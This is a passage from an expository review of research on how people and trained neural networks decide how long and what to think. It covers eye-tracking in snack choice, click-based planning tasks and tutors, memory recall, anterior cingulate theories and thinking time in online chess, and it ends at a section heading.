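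People's choices may not reveal whether they deliberate to become more confident or to choose a more valuable option. Bénon and colleagues compared their confidence-based rule with one that maximises the value of the chosen option. The value rule led to longer deliberation on average, but changing the parameters affected both rules in very similar ways. This suggests that monitoring confidence is a good way to pursue value. It also makes it hard to show that people want confidence for its own sake.

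### Evidence that people misallocate their time

People may use their time inefficiently when they think longest about close choices. *Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (Oud, Krajbich and colleagues, 2016) reports that people spend too long on problems where the options differ little in reward. The incentives favoured spending time on problems where the best option was worth much more than the others, but people did not respond to these incentives.

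Suppose five more seconds of thought would raise a person's chance of choosing correctly from 70% to 80%. This gains one point on average if the better option is worth 10 points more, but only a tenth of a point if it is worth one point more. If the person could earn half a point elsewhere in those five seconds, the extra thought is worthwhile only in the first case.

Oud and colleagues supported their claim with an intervention that cut people off when their decisions took too long, which improved how people allocated their time. If people had already been dividing their time in the way that earned the most reward, the interruption could not have helped. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on guessing, from people's own behaviour, what they give up by thinking for another second.

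In a laboratory experiment from his doctoral thesis, Bhui found another way in which people lose money through their use of time. Participants worked on a demanding task after getting information about how long it would take. Once the task ran longer than they expected, they valued their time much more highly. They sped up, did worse work and gave up earnings. Similar impatience on unusually long trials could also contribute to the rising cost that Drugowitsch and colleagues estimated. In another chapter, Bhui developed a method for testing whether individuals divide their deliberation time optimally. Russek and colleagues cite his work, along with that of Oud and colleagues, as a challenge to the view that people balance accuracy against time.

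Other evidence suggests that people manage their time better than this. In research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Know When to Move On*, participants practised several tasks and then had a fixed time to complete as many trials as they liked. Working faster left time for more trials but led to mistakes. Participants earned nearly as much as they could have with ideal timing, in both simple and more complex tasks. In *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, Otto and Daw found that people also adjust their mental effort to what their time is worth.

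People can misjudge how long to think and still earn nearly the maximum. Suppose a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and a two-second gap separates questions. If the chance of a correct answer after *t* seconds is 1 − ½e^(−*t*), the best time to spend on each question is about 1.5 seconds. Someone who spends 50% longer earns only about 5% less. People could also find a good general pace but fail to move time from less important problems to more important ones.

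In reply to Oud and colleagues, Lee and Daunizeau question whether a choice between similarly rated options is unimportant. Two foods may have the same overall rating although one is tastier and the other healthier. Choosing between them means deciding which quality matters more, which may deserve some thought. This argument is reasonable for foods, but it doesn't apply when the experimenter sets the rewards and the options differ only in how many points they are worth.

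Another possible defence is that people care about being right even when few points depend on it. A person who cares enough could reasonably spend a long time on a choice worth one point. As with the cost of control, researchers would have to separately measure how much people care, for example by finding out how much money they will give up to learn which of two nearly equal options was better.

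## Eye movements, mouse clicks and recall as traces of thought

A response time shows how long someone thought, but not what they thought about. Two diners might each take three seconds to choose between fish, pasta and soup, even if one compares the fish with the pasta and the other thinks mostly about the soup. The theory predicts which thought should come next as well as when to stop, so response times can test only part of it.

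Choices reveal little about the steps in a person's thinking either. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) studied a task with only eight possible routes but over 2.7 billion sequences in which a person could consider the stops along them.

Researchers therefore use process tracing, which records an outward sign of each step. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud, but what people say is only loosely related to the steps and is hard to compare with a mathematical model. Payne and colleagues hid the information people needed until they clicked on it, so each click showed what someone was considering. Eye movements can also show this, without any clicking.

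### Where people look when choosing a snack

*Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) analysed two published experiments that tracked people's eyes as they chose snacks. Participants first rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices among snacks they had rated positively. Each choice was between two snacks in one experiment and among three in the other.

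The model is a metalevel MDP in which each computation is a brief look at one snack. The look brings to mind a noisy impression, *x*, of how much the person would enjoy the snack. The belief state holds an estimate μ of each snack's value and its precision λ, which is 1 divided by the variance. After each impression, the person updates the beliefs about that snack:

new λ = λ + 1/σ²

new μ = (λ × μ + *x*/σ²) / new λ

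where σ² is the variance of the impressions. Every impression has a small cost, and moving to a different snack adds a switching cost.

In the best-fitting model, σ was 2.6 times the standard deviation of the snacks' values, so the first impression moves the estimate only 13% of the way towards *x*. If each impression takes a tenth of a second, as the researchers assumed, the impressions count as much as the person's initial beliefs after about 0.7 seconds of looking. Switching carries the same penalty as another quarter of a second of looking.

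Like any computation, another look is worthwhile only if it might change the choice. Suppose a diner's estimates for three snacks are 1, 0.7 and 0, in standard deviations of value, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second snack has a 27% chance of being worth more than the first's current estimate, and the third has a 2% chance. The diner should therefore concentrate on the first two. But if the diner hasn't looked at the third snack yet, so that its standard deviation is still 1, its chance is 16% and it may deserve a look.

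With only two snacks, a change in either estimate can reverse their order. The diner should therefore look at the snack whose estimate is more uncertain, regardless of which estimate is higher.

Callaway and colleagues fitted the model to half the choices and tested it on the other half. They used one set of parameters for both experiments, so any difference the model predicts between choices with two snacks and choices with three comes from the theory and not from separate fitting.

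People tended to move their eyes to snacks they had looked at less. This could be partly automatic, because a person can only move to a different snack, and the current one has usually had the most attention. But when there were three snacks, people still tended to pick the one they had looked at less of the other two.

People also looked more at the leading snacks when there were three. The chance that they were looking at the worst one started near a third and fell quickly. If a snack's real appeal directly drew their gaze, they should have looked less at the worst one from the start. This change over time suggests that gaze follows the estimates people form while deciding. After looking at two snacks, people were more likely to return to the first before looking at the third if they had rated the first one highly.

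The model also offers two explanations for the familiar finding that people tend to choose whatever they have looked at longest. Participants chose only among snacks they liked, so if they began by expecting average snacks, looking at one would usually raise their estimate of its value. With three snacks, a high estimate also leads people to look at that snack more.

The model's fit was far from perfect. It too often chose between two snacks after looking at only one, whereas people usually looked at both. It also took too long over difficult choices among three snacks. The attentional drift-diffusion model matched some of the gaze patterns better, but it takes where people look, and for how long, from the recorded data instead of predicting them. We can't tell from the results whether people favour the top two snacks specifically or simply look more at a snack the higher they estimate its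 value.

### Planning one click at a time

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues used a task in which a cartoon spider sits in the middle of a web. The player chooses three moves and collects the reward at each stop. Each reward is −10, −5, +5 or +10 with equal probability. The rewards are hidden, but the player can click on a stop to reveal its reward and then must wait three seconds before clicking again. In the first two experiments, players could click only on stops next to the start or next to one they had already revealed.

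The belief state is the set of rewards revealed so far. Each click has a cost, and stopping earns the expected total of the best route. The researchers calculated the optimal policy for different costs per click. In this web, that policy mostly continues along whichever route looks best so far (best-first search) and stops when one route is far enough ahead of the others.

The 95 players in the first experiment earned 0.92 points less per round than the highest expected score for the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They clicked on a route with the highest expected value 82% of the time, compared with 52% for random clicking. But they gave too little weight to how far the best route was ahead of the second best.

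The optimal model best predicted the clicks of 45 players, and best-first search best predicted those of 41. Since best-first search is almost optimal in this web, these players might have been adapting to the task or using a favourite method. The second experiment distinguished between these possibilities by giving three groups different webs, each with four separate paths of five stops.

| Where the large rewards are | Rewards there | Near-optimal strategy |
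|---|---|---|
| First stop of each path | −20, +1 or +20 | Check the first stop of every path |
| Anywhere | −10, −5, +5 or +10 | Continue along the most promising path |
| Last stop of each path | −40 or +20 | Follow one path to its end |

In the third web, the last stop on a path has a two-thirds chance of being worth +20, and every other stop is worth 1 or −1. Once a player finds a +20, no other path can be more than eight points better, so there is little reason to look further. Small losses at the beginning of a path shouldn't deter the player, although they would in the second web.

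Each group's clicks most resembled the strategy that suited its web, and none of these strategies alone could explain the clicks of all three groups. A myopic model also predicted people's clicks poorly and earned less than the optimal policy.

Players departed most clearly from the optimal policy in a third experiment, which let them click on any stop in any order. When rewards were similar throughout the web, players revealed stops in the order they would visit them 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the optimal policy. This habit lost them very little. When the largest rewards were at the end, most players looked there first.

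In a fourth experiment, people planned a road trip by typing in the names of cities to see hotel prices. They looked up a city out of travel order only 7% of the time, and more often when this was more valuable. The optimal model predicted their searches best once the researchers added a preference for travel order, but without it, a model that checks the nearest cities first did better. Thinking forwards may be easier because people can imagine what an action leads to more readily than what might have led to an outcome. But the researchers added the preference after seeing this behaviour rather than deriving it from the theory.

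### Teaching people to plan

A computer that can work out the best way to plan can also teach it to people. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, built a tutor for a game played on a three-step web. The first stop was worth at most 4 points, the second at most 8 and the third at most 48. Each click to check a stop cost $1 in game money. The best strategy is to check the last stops first and, on finding a +48, go there without checking anything else.

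The tutor compares each click with the best one available:

loss(*b*, *c*) = max Q(*b*, *c*′) − Q(*b*, *c*)

where *b* is the learner's belief state, *c* the chosen click and *c*′ any possible click. A poor click leads to a delay, and the tutor highlights what would have been better. It also corrects learners who move the spider too early or too late.

The table shows average scores in later tests without the tutor. A score of 0 is what random routes would earn, and 100 is optimal or nearly so. With "action feedback", learners found out which move they should have made. The effect size, *d*, is the tutor's advantage over practice without feedback, in standard deviations.

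| Test | Tutor | Action feedback | No feedback | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94 | 74 | 77 | 0.59 |
| Longer routes | 75 | 57 | 58 | 0.44 |
| Longer routes, a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 | 0.69 |
| Web with similar rewards everywhere* | 77 | 63 | 59 | 0.61 |
| Road trip | 52 | 49 | 44 | 0.18 |

*These learners also trained on this kind of web.

In the first test, people trained by the tutor began at a last stop 98% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had practised without feedback. This difference accounted for the trained group's whole advantage. The untrained group's score of 77 shows that people can plan fairly well without finding the best strategy.

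The benefit was much smaller in the road trip, even though checking the destinations first was a good strategy there too. The tutor's advantage over action feedback was not statistically significant in that test. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy they had learned where it was no longer especially useful. They seem to have learned a particular procedure rather than how to judge when it is worth using.

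Another approach is to give people written instructions. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) converted computer-discovered strategies into flowcharts. The flowcharts improved people's planning in three kinds of task and worked better than training with feedback on performance. Both methods depend on a correct description of the task. The tutor in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies from Biased Models* allows for errors in that description, and it helped people even when the errors were large enough to make an ordinary tutor ineffective. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends strategy discovery and tutoring to problems where people can't observe everything that matters.

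### When to give up on a memory

Trying to remember a name takes time and may fail, so a person has to decide when to stop trying. They may feel that they know the name before they can say it. In *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) propose that this feeling guides the decision to keep searching.

In their model, progress towards recall, *z*, changes by a random amount at each step:

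*z*(*t*) = *z*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*)

The average of *x* is the strength of the memory, and the person recalls the word when *z* reaches 1. They don't know this strength, so they estimate it from their progress and the time spent so far. This estimate corresponds to the feeling of knowing. They keep searching as long as the value of computation (VOC) is positive.

With the values that best fitted the first experiment, if progress has reached 0.3 after one second, recall is estimated to take another 2.5 seconds. If it has only reached 0.3 after three seconds, the estimate is another seven. A very weak memory soon looks hopeless, while a moderately strong one can look promising for some time before the person gives up. The model therefore predicts that people recall strong memories faster but take longer to abandon them.

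Earlier research had found that people report a stronger feeling of knowing after a longer unsuccessful search, but they might infer that feeling from how long they searched. Callaway and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring memory strength beforehand. People saw 40 pictures, each paired with a word, and then tried twice to recall each word from its picture. In the final round, they earned three cents for a correct word and lost one cent for a wrong one. They could skip a picture without penalty, and earned a little more for responding quickly.

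The 506 people in the analysis recalled words about a second faster if they had got them right in both earlier attempts than if they had got them right in neither. When they skipped a picture, they took about 0.4 seconds longer if they had recalled its word both times. Faster recall alone is not evidence that people control how long they search, because stronger memories would come to mind sooner anyway. The longer search before skipping is better evidence, and a model that gave up at random times could not reproduce it with any parameter values.

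In a second experiment, 501 people could recall the word for either of two pictures. They saw one picture at a time and pressed keys to switch between them. Callaway and colleagues predicted their behaviour with the memory parameters from the first experiment. As predicted, people stayed longer with a picture when its word was easier for them to recall. They also left it sooner when the other word was easier, with a difference of about 0.4 seconds between the easiest and hardest words.

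The last look at a picture was 0.87 seconds longer than earlier looks on average, whereas people's last look at a snack was shorter than their earlier ones. The theory predicts both results. Someone choosing a snack can decide at any moment, even partway through a look, so the last look is often cut short. But someone trying to remember a word has to continue until it comes to mind, so it makes sense to commit to one memory once it seems strong enough, which makes the last look longer. Random switching could also produce some long final looks, but it would produce many long looks at the picture with the weaker memory too, and those were rare.

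The model assumes that people can perfectly observe their progress towards recall, which Callaway and colleagues consider unrealistic. People may instead rely on how familiar the picture seems, or remember that they failed to produce its word before. To test the second possibility, the researchers repeated the analysis of skipping using only earlier attempts in which people gave either the right word or one from another pair. The effect was slightly smaller but still clear. The results show that people use some indication of a memory's strength, but not where that indication comes from.

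### Does a look or a click stand for a thought?

The snack study relies on the eye–mind assumption that people are usually thinking about what they are looking at. Participants could recognise a familiar chocolate bar at a glance, so later looks matter only if they accompany further thoughts about it. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that reproduces most of the gaze patterns. Their paper, *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, cites experiments in which people looked at places on a screen assigned to items they could not see. Their gaze and choices followed patterns similar to those for visible items, which suggests that people were not looking just to collect visual information.

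Repeated looking also fits the assumption, though less clearly. In *Attention as foraging for information and value*, people needed four numbers to make a choice but looked at them 6.6 times on average, and sometimes as many as 14. They may have been thinking about the numbers again, or they may have forgotten them.

Gaze can also mislead. In *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, one monkey preferred to look at the bars that showed how sweet a reward was and the other at the bars that showed how likely it was, but both used both kinds of information when they chose. Chen and colleagues also point to an experiment in which macaques had to keep looking at a picture to select it, so their gaze could not reliably show what they were considering.

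Some tasks can be interpreted without the eye–mind assumption. In *Adaptive Sampling of Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Cassey, Evens and colleagues, 2013), people compared the directions of two patterns of moving dots, each of which started moving only when they looked at it. They spent more time on the noisier pattern, as an ideal observer would. This supports the idea that uncertainty guides looking, but people were gathering evidence from the screen, not from memory or imagination.

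A click is a clearer record of thought than a glance, but it also gives people information from outside their heads. The click experiments therefore measure how people value information, which the researchers treat as a model of how people value computation. The revealed rewards stay on the screen, whereas someone planning in their head has to remember them and may imagine them wrongly. People can also think between clicks, and the tutor can't give feedback on those thoughts.

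Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues defend the method by noting that earlier studies, which inferred planning from choices alone, also found that people concentrate on promising routes and drop those that begin with a large loss. People's preference for considering stops in travel order also supports the method, because the task did nothing to encourage it and they probably brought it from ordinary planning.

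But the players also readily looked for large rewards at the end of a path, whereas many studies find that people neglect distant consequences. Callaway and colleagues suggest that intensive practice with immediate feedback made the players more far-sighted. Having the future laid out on a screen may also have helped.

The teaching experiments can't show how closely clicking resembles unaided planning. Even in the road trip, the test least like the training, people looked up each fact they needed and could see the whole map. A better test would be to train people with clicks and then have them plan from memory.

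## Brain recordings and neural network models

The theory describes which thoughts a good controller would choose, but not how neurons could make that choice. Chen and colleagues point out that most models of metareasoning represent beliefs as explicit numbers, such as an estimate and its precision, whereas a brain spreads information across many neurons. Some researchers have looked for a brain region that assesses whether control is worthwhile. Others have trained artificial networks to choose their own computations and compared the networks' activity with brain recordings.

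### The anterior cingulate proposal

Shenhav and colleagues proposed that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, estimates the expected value of control. In their proposal, this region monitors for signs such as conflict and chooses the control signal, and the lateral prefrontal cortex, nearer the side of the head, applies it.

*Dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the value of control* (Shenhav, Cohen and Botvinick, 2016) reviews the evidence. Brain scans show more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate when people make errors, face conflicting responses or stand to gain more from control. Monkeys are more likely to follow the current rule on the next trial when neurons there signal it more strongly. Damaging or inactivating the region can make people and animals worse at correcting errors, and electrical stimulation has made patients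 feel willing to persevere. But studies of patients with damage have had mixed results, and stimulation through the scalp also reaches neighbouring regions. *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, 2026) reports that damage in patients disrupts a brain signal for completing a goal, but disrupted monitoring alone could explain that effect.

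Scalp recordings support the theory's two main components. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, people performed best when they expected a larger reward and expected getting it to depend more on their effort. Each expectation increased two electrical signals, one related to evaluating the cue and one to preparing control. This suggests that the brain evaluates incentives before it allocates control, but it doesn't show that the anterior cingulate does the evaluating.

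Several quantities usually rise together, which makes it hard to work out what the region itself calculates. Kolling and others proposed that it tracks the value of leaving the current activity for something else. When a forager picks berries from a bush, moving on becomes more attractive as the bush empties, and the choice becomes harder until the two options are equally good. After that point the choice gets easier, so the region's activity should fall if it tracks the need for control, but keep rising if it tracks the value of moving on. In two experiments, Shenhav and others found that activity peaked when the options were about equal.

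Greater difficulty can make control more or less worthwhile, so the peak is consistent with the theory but does not show that the region calculates a value.

Another theory is that the region compares outcomes with expectations and signals surprise. In 2020, Vassena and others tested the two theories by scanning 22 people who had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of pictures. Activity in the region matched the surprise theory better. To work out what the rival theory predicted, they had assumed that people deliberately settle for less evidence on hard choices to beat the deadline. Their analysis of people's choices seemed to confirm this assumption.

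Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav reanalysed those choices in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*. They assumed that people require less and less evidence as the deadline approaches, however hard the choice is. This model fitted much better, and with it people seemed, if anything, to require more evidence on hard choices. Hard choices take longer, so they tend to end after the requirement has fallen. If a model leaves out this fall, its results wrongly suggest a special rule for hard choices. The researchers confirmed this by simulating decisions without such a rule and fitting the earlier kind of model, which still produced apparent evidence of one. The reanalysis weakens the 2020 evidence against the value of control, but it doesn't provide evidence that the region calculates that value.

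In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025) argue that neither theory explains all the data. For example, activity in the region rises as people have to remember more words, even when the experiment balances surprise across conditions. Their model uses surprise to learn how much control is worthwhile. It reproduced activity in the memory task, the foraging task and the 2020 experiment without tuning its parameters. In the 2020 experiment, however, it did so by adding a signal for control to a signal for expected value. A model that can combine several signals has more ways to fit the data, so predicting a new result would be a better test.

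A new prediction failed in the preregistered brain-scanning study *Motivational control of habits*, which used cues that prompt people to press a button for a particular outcome. After that outcome lost its value, people should have needed more control to resist the cue, so the researchers expected more activity in the region, but they found less. They concluded that people had not increased their control. This would reconcile the result with the theory, but only by giving up the assumption that led to the prediction.

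A brain signal that tracks the value of an option also may not track the value of thinking about it. Seamans, White and colleagues (2024), in *Neural basis of cognitive control signals in anterior cingulate cortex*, found that groups of neurons in rats closely tracked the value of a lever on every trial. They interpret this as a sign of mental effort, but an animal needs to know a lever's value even when it chooses without effort.

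### A network that chooses its own queries

Chen and colleagues started instead with a mechanism that could learn to select computations. Their model is a recurrent neural network, a set of connected units whose activity at each step depends on the new input and on their activity at the previous step. The network can therefore carry information from one step to the next.

At each step the network takes either a physical action, such as taking the bus, or a mental action, such as recalling a trip. A mental action sends a query to a separate module, which might retrieve a memory or simulate an outcome. The answer becomes part of the network's next input, and each query incurs a small penalty.

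Reinforcement learning gradually changes the network's connections over millions of practice problems to increase the total reward minus penalties. The researchers then freeze the connections, so the network can adapt to a new problem only through changes in its activity.

This training has the same objective as a metalevel MDP. But in a metalevel MDP, the researcher specifies what the belief state contains and how each computation changes it, whereas the network has to learn both. The network outputs a probability for every action and an estimate of future reward, which the training procedure uses as a baseline. It does not calculate a separate VOC for each query.

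In the snack-choice task, a network with 48 units was trained on 12 million simulated choices. Each query returned a noisy sample of one snack's value. Sampling the same snack again deducted 0.005 points and switching to another deducted 0.12, on a scale where the snacks' values had a standard deviation of 4.33. The trained network's queries, like people's gaze, shifted away from the worst of three snacks.

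Chen and colleagues tested whether the network had learned to represent belief states. They calculated what an ideal reasoner would believe after the same samples, then tried to read these beliefs from the network's activity with linear decoders, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the units' activity. The decoders recovered the estimated value of each snack, the precision of each estimate and the snack under consideration almost perfectly.

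With two snacks, each estimate also had its own direction in the space of possible activity patterns. Sampling a 4 from the left snack and then a 6 from the right one produced roughly the same activity pattern as sampling them in the opposite order. Later samples changed the activity less than earlier ones, as expected when estimates become more certain. Decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it in this form. Researchers could test that by shifting the activity along one of these directions and checking whether the network's next query changes as predicted.

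### Comparisons with monkeys

The orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, signals the value of options. Rich and Wallis (2016) recorded from it while macaques chose between two pictures whose rewards they had learned. A decoder showed that the activity alternated between the values of the two pictures, as if the monkey were considering each in turn. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on a similar task and analysed its activity in much the same way.

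| Measure | Macaques | Network |
|---|---|---|
| More periods representing the chosen option than the other | *t*(43) = 5.23 | *t*(4) = 9.35 |
| Effect of the chosen option's value on switching | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| Effect of the unchosen option's value on switching | +0.32 | +0.18 |
| More switching before wrong choices than right ones | *t*(42) = 2.77 | *t*(4) = 11.89 |

All eight results are statistically significant. The effects on switching are consistent with the theory, since reconsidering is more worthwhile when the alternative is valuable and less worthwhile when the favourite is clearly better. The effects have the same directions in the monkeys and the network, but their relative sizes differ. The unchosen option's value had the larger effect in the monkeys, while the chosen option's value had by far the larger effect in the network. The network's high *t* values come from five training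 runs with at least 100,000 simulated trials each, so they mainly reflect agreement between the runs.

The pattern of when the network switched between options is more informative than the alternation itself. The alternation is unsurprising because the network could consider only one option at a time and the researchers trained its decoder to identify that option's value.

Chen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings by McGinty and Lupkin (2023), whose display required macaques to look directly at each option to judge it. In the 28 sessions they could analyse, the value of the first option appeared in orbitofrontal activity before the value of the second. The network showed the same order, but so would almost any system that learned about the options one after the other. The monkeys and the network were also alike in a less obvious way that the task did not require. When information about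 the second option arrived, the signal for the first rotated into a different pattern of activity, and the second option's signal then took up a pattern close to the one the first had used.

### Comparisons with human planning

The next test used an eye-tracking experiment by Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024). People had 15 seconds to plan and follow a route through a branching map of 11 places, and could see the reward at a place only while looking at it. The network could query a place to reveal its reward and connections, with a penalty of 0.24 points per query.

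Both people and the network preferred to look next at places at the end of paths with higher total rewards so far (regression weights of 0.004 for people and 0.009 for the network), which resembles best-first search. Both also rechecked places, particularly ones that led to good outcomes. A planner with perfect memory would have no reason to do this, and adding noise to the network's memory strengthened the tendency. Unlike the network, people looked back at the previous place on a path more often than chance. The similarities between people and the network don't explain why people plan forwards, because the researchers prevented the network from checking a place before the one leading to it.

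The network updated its plans in a slightly optimistic way. When it found a good reward, it became more likely to make the move that led there. It should also have become less likely to make a move when both places beyond that move turned out to be bad, but it did not. Chen and colleagues found that this optimism had little effect on the network's behaviour.

Vikbladh, Russek and Burgess (2024) studied how people plan without a map on the screen. People memorised a loop of nine objects, then judged offers such as "start at the taxi, gain two points for each animal, lose one for anything else, and stop at the first red object". The researchers recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In people who seemed to work through the loop, starting one object earlier produced a similar sequence of activity, delayed by a constant amount. At first these signals came from the hippocampus,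 a region important for memory, and a week later they also came from the prefrontal cortex.

Chen and colleagues' network queried the next object in the loop 97% of the time, and its activity showed the same kind of shift. This supports the idea that people simulate the sequence step by step, but it is weaker evidence about how they choose what to compute, because the loop already determines which object comes next.

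### Learning how much to plan

An earlier model learned when to plan but had less choice about what to think. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a network to reach a goal in a small maze as many times as possible in 20 seconds. A real move took 400 milliseconds. The network could instead spend 120 milliseconds on a rollout, an imagined run of up to eight moves drawn from its current tendencies. Rollouts had no penalty besides the time they took. The network could choose whether to do another rollout but couldn't select the moves in it.

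After training, rollouts made up about 30% of the network's steps. The network became more likely to make a rollout's first move if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't. Preventing rollouts reduced the rewards the network collected. Moving the same number of rollouts to random times also reduced them, which shows that the network had learned when rollouts were useful.

Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to 94 people. Both people and the network planned more before the first move and when the goal was far away. People's thinking time had a correlation of 0.19 with the network's probability of a rollout in the same situation, and 0.27 with distance to the goal. After controlling for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, so the network explains only a little that distance doesn't.

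Jensen and colleagues also compared rollouts with hippocampal replay. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places. When the rat rests, these cells can fire in a sequence that traces a path. In recordings from 37 sessions in a changing maze, a rat's next move matched the first move of a replay more often if the replayed path reached the goal. There was no clear difference on trials where the rat didn't know where the reward was.

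A rat that already intended to take the right path might both replay it and follow it, even if the replay had no effect. Jensen and colleagues therefore looked at successive replays while the rat stayed still. The third was more likely to reach the goal than the first (*p* = 0.009), with weaker evidence for the second (*p* = 0.068). We would expect this if each replay improved the plan. But the rats may also have stopped replaying once they found a good path, in which case the early replays in longer sequences would be mostly unsuccessful. We also can't learn much from these data about what rats give up by thinking longer, because they had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway.

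### What a match can establish

The trained networks show that a system of simple units can learn to choose useful computations without being given a formula for their value. This makes the theory more plausible as an account of brains, but other mechanisms could produce similar recordings. For example, *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection* (2026) describes a model in which replay arises from the hippocampal network's own bursts of activity and still influences where the animal goes. That model doesn't need a prefrontal controller that triggers replay when it is worth the time.

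Matching parts of the models to parts of the brain is also an interpretation. Both research groups treat the network as the prefrontal cortex and the source of simulated outcomes as the hippocampus or other regions, but neither model reproduces these areas' anatomy. Neither group compared its model with recordings from the dorsal anterior cingulate, so the comparisons don't test Shenhav and colleagues' proposal. The networks also needed millions of practice problems, whereas people in the maze experiment performed well right after reading the instructions and seeing a demonstration.

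Changing the cost of a query can show which similarities depend on weighing costs and benefits. In the planning task, raising the cost strengthened the network's preference for promising paths. Raising it in the picture-choice task would test whether the network's switching pattern also depends on the cost of thinking or would appear in any network that considers one option at a time.

Jensen and colleagues predict that a replay with a better outcome than expected will shift prefrontal activity towards the replayed moves, and that a replay with a worse one will shift it away. Researchers would need to record from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex at the same time to see whether these shifts follow replays. To establish that the replays cause the shifts, they would also have to interrupt some replays and see whether the shifts disappear.

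## Thinking time in millions of chess games

Russek and colleagues used online chess to test whether people think longer when thinking is more valuable. Online players may have played thousands of games, whereas people in a laboratory study have an hour or so to learn how much thinking helps. The penalty for thinking, which the experimenter usually sets in a laboratory, is part of the game in chess, because each second comes off the player's clock and a player who runs out of time loses. The researchers analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019, under its 11 standard time limits. The fastest games gave each player 60 seconds in total, and the slowest gave 30 minutes plus 20 seconds after every move. The researchers left out roughly the first seven moves on each side, which players often know by heart.

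### What a deeper search would gain

To measure what thinking could gain in each position, Russek and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish scores a position at a glance with a neural network and then improves the score by searching through possible moves and replies. At depth 1, it tries each available move and scores the resulting position at a glance. At depth 15, it nominally looks 15 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player), and it then plays better than a human grandmaster. The researchers took the depth-1 choice as a stand-in for a player's first idea and the depth-15 scores as the truth. They converted all scores into chances of winning, from 0 to 1, based on the results of games in which neither player was short of time. Then

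benefit of computation = U(best move after deep search) − U(best move after shallow search)

where U is the chance of winning according to the deep search. The value of computation is this benefit minus the cost of the clock time.

In one position from the games, the shallow search recommends that Black's queen take a pawn. The deeper search shows that this would let White sacrifice a rook and deliver checkmate, and that Black should offer to trade queens instead, so the benefit is large. In another position, both searches recommend the same capture with a rook, so the benefit is zero.

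### Longer thought where it pays

Under all 11 time limits, players thought longer in positions with a larger benefit. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in 60-second games and 6.7 seconds in 600-second games. These differences are large for such fast games. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) analysed Lichess games in which players averaged 1.6 seconds a move under the 60-second limit and 10.3 seconds under the 600-second limit.

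The relation was concave, meaning that each further increase in benefit added less thinking time than the one before. The square root of the benefit predicted thinking time better than the benefit itself.

Stronger players' thinking time depended more on the benefit of thinking, though the difference was modest. This might only mean that Stockfish's first ideas are more like those of strong players than those of weak ones. Russek and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with first ideas from a program trained to imitate weaker players, and got the same result. But a weak player may be unable to find what a search 15 half-moves deep finds, however long they think. Thinking would then benefit them less than the measure implies, and their seemingly poor use of time could be partly a sensible response to their limits.

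Positions with a large benefit may differ from others in many ways, so Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, compared players facing the same position. They picked two middlegame positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times, one with a benefit of 0 and the other about 0.15. Players spent longer on both in slower games, but the increase was much steeper in the position where thinking could help. The extra time improved their moves only in that position, and the improvement soon levelled off.

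Weaker players took more extra time there than stronger ones, and their moves improved more. Strong players already chose well in the fastest games. Across positions, strong players adjust their thinking time more to the benefit of thinking, but they don't necessarily think longer in every position where that benefit is large, since they may see the right move sooner. This comparison covers only two positions, though, so some other difference between them could explain why time mattered more in one.

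### When the player cannot know the answer

The benefit of computation depends on what a search would find, which a player can't know before searching. A fairer measure is the expected benefit, given what the player might believe at the start of the turn. Russek and colleagues considered the five moves that looked best at depth 1. They modelled the player's belief about each move as a bell curve centred on its depth-1 score, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between its depth-1 and depth-15 scores. The expected benefit is then the value of perfect information about these five moves.

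For example, a player might think one move gives a 55% chance of winning and another gives 50%. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the second move could easily be better, and learning the true chances before moving would raise the player's chance of winning by 3.5 points on average. If each standard deviation is only 2 points, learning them would add less than a tenth of a point.

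The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the true benefit did. Cases where the true benefit is zero, because the player's first idea is already the best move, are especially telling. In one endgame, only one king move stops White's plan, and the shallow search picks it by a narrow margin. A player who chose it at once would lose nothing, but couldn't know that without checking. In ten-minute games, even when the true benefit was zero, players thought about four seconds longer for every 0.1 increase in the expected benefit.

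The theory predicts this, since a computation's value depends on what it might reveal. But the measure still relies on the deep search for the size, though not the direction, of the error in each first impression. Russek and colleagues suggest that people could learn to predict such errors from features of a position. Positions with large errors are also likely to be complicated, and players might slow down in complicated positions even if they have no sense of what thinking is worth.

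### The price of a second

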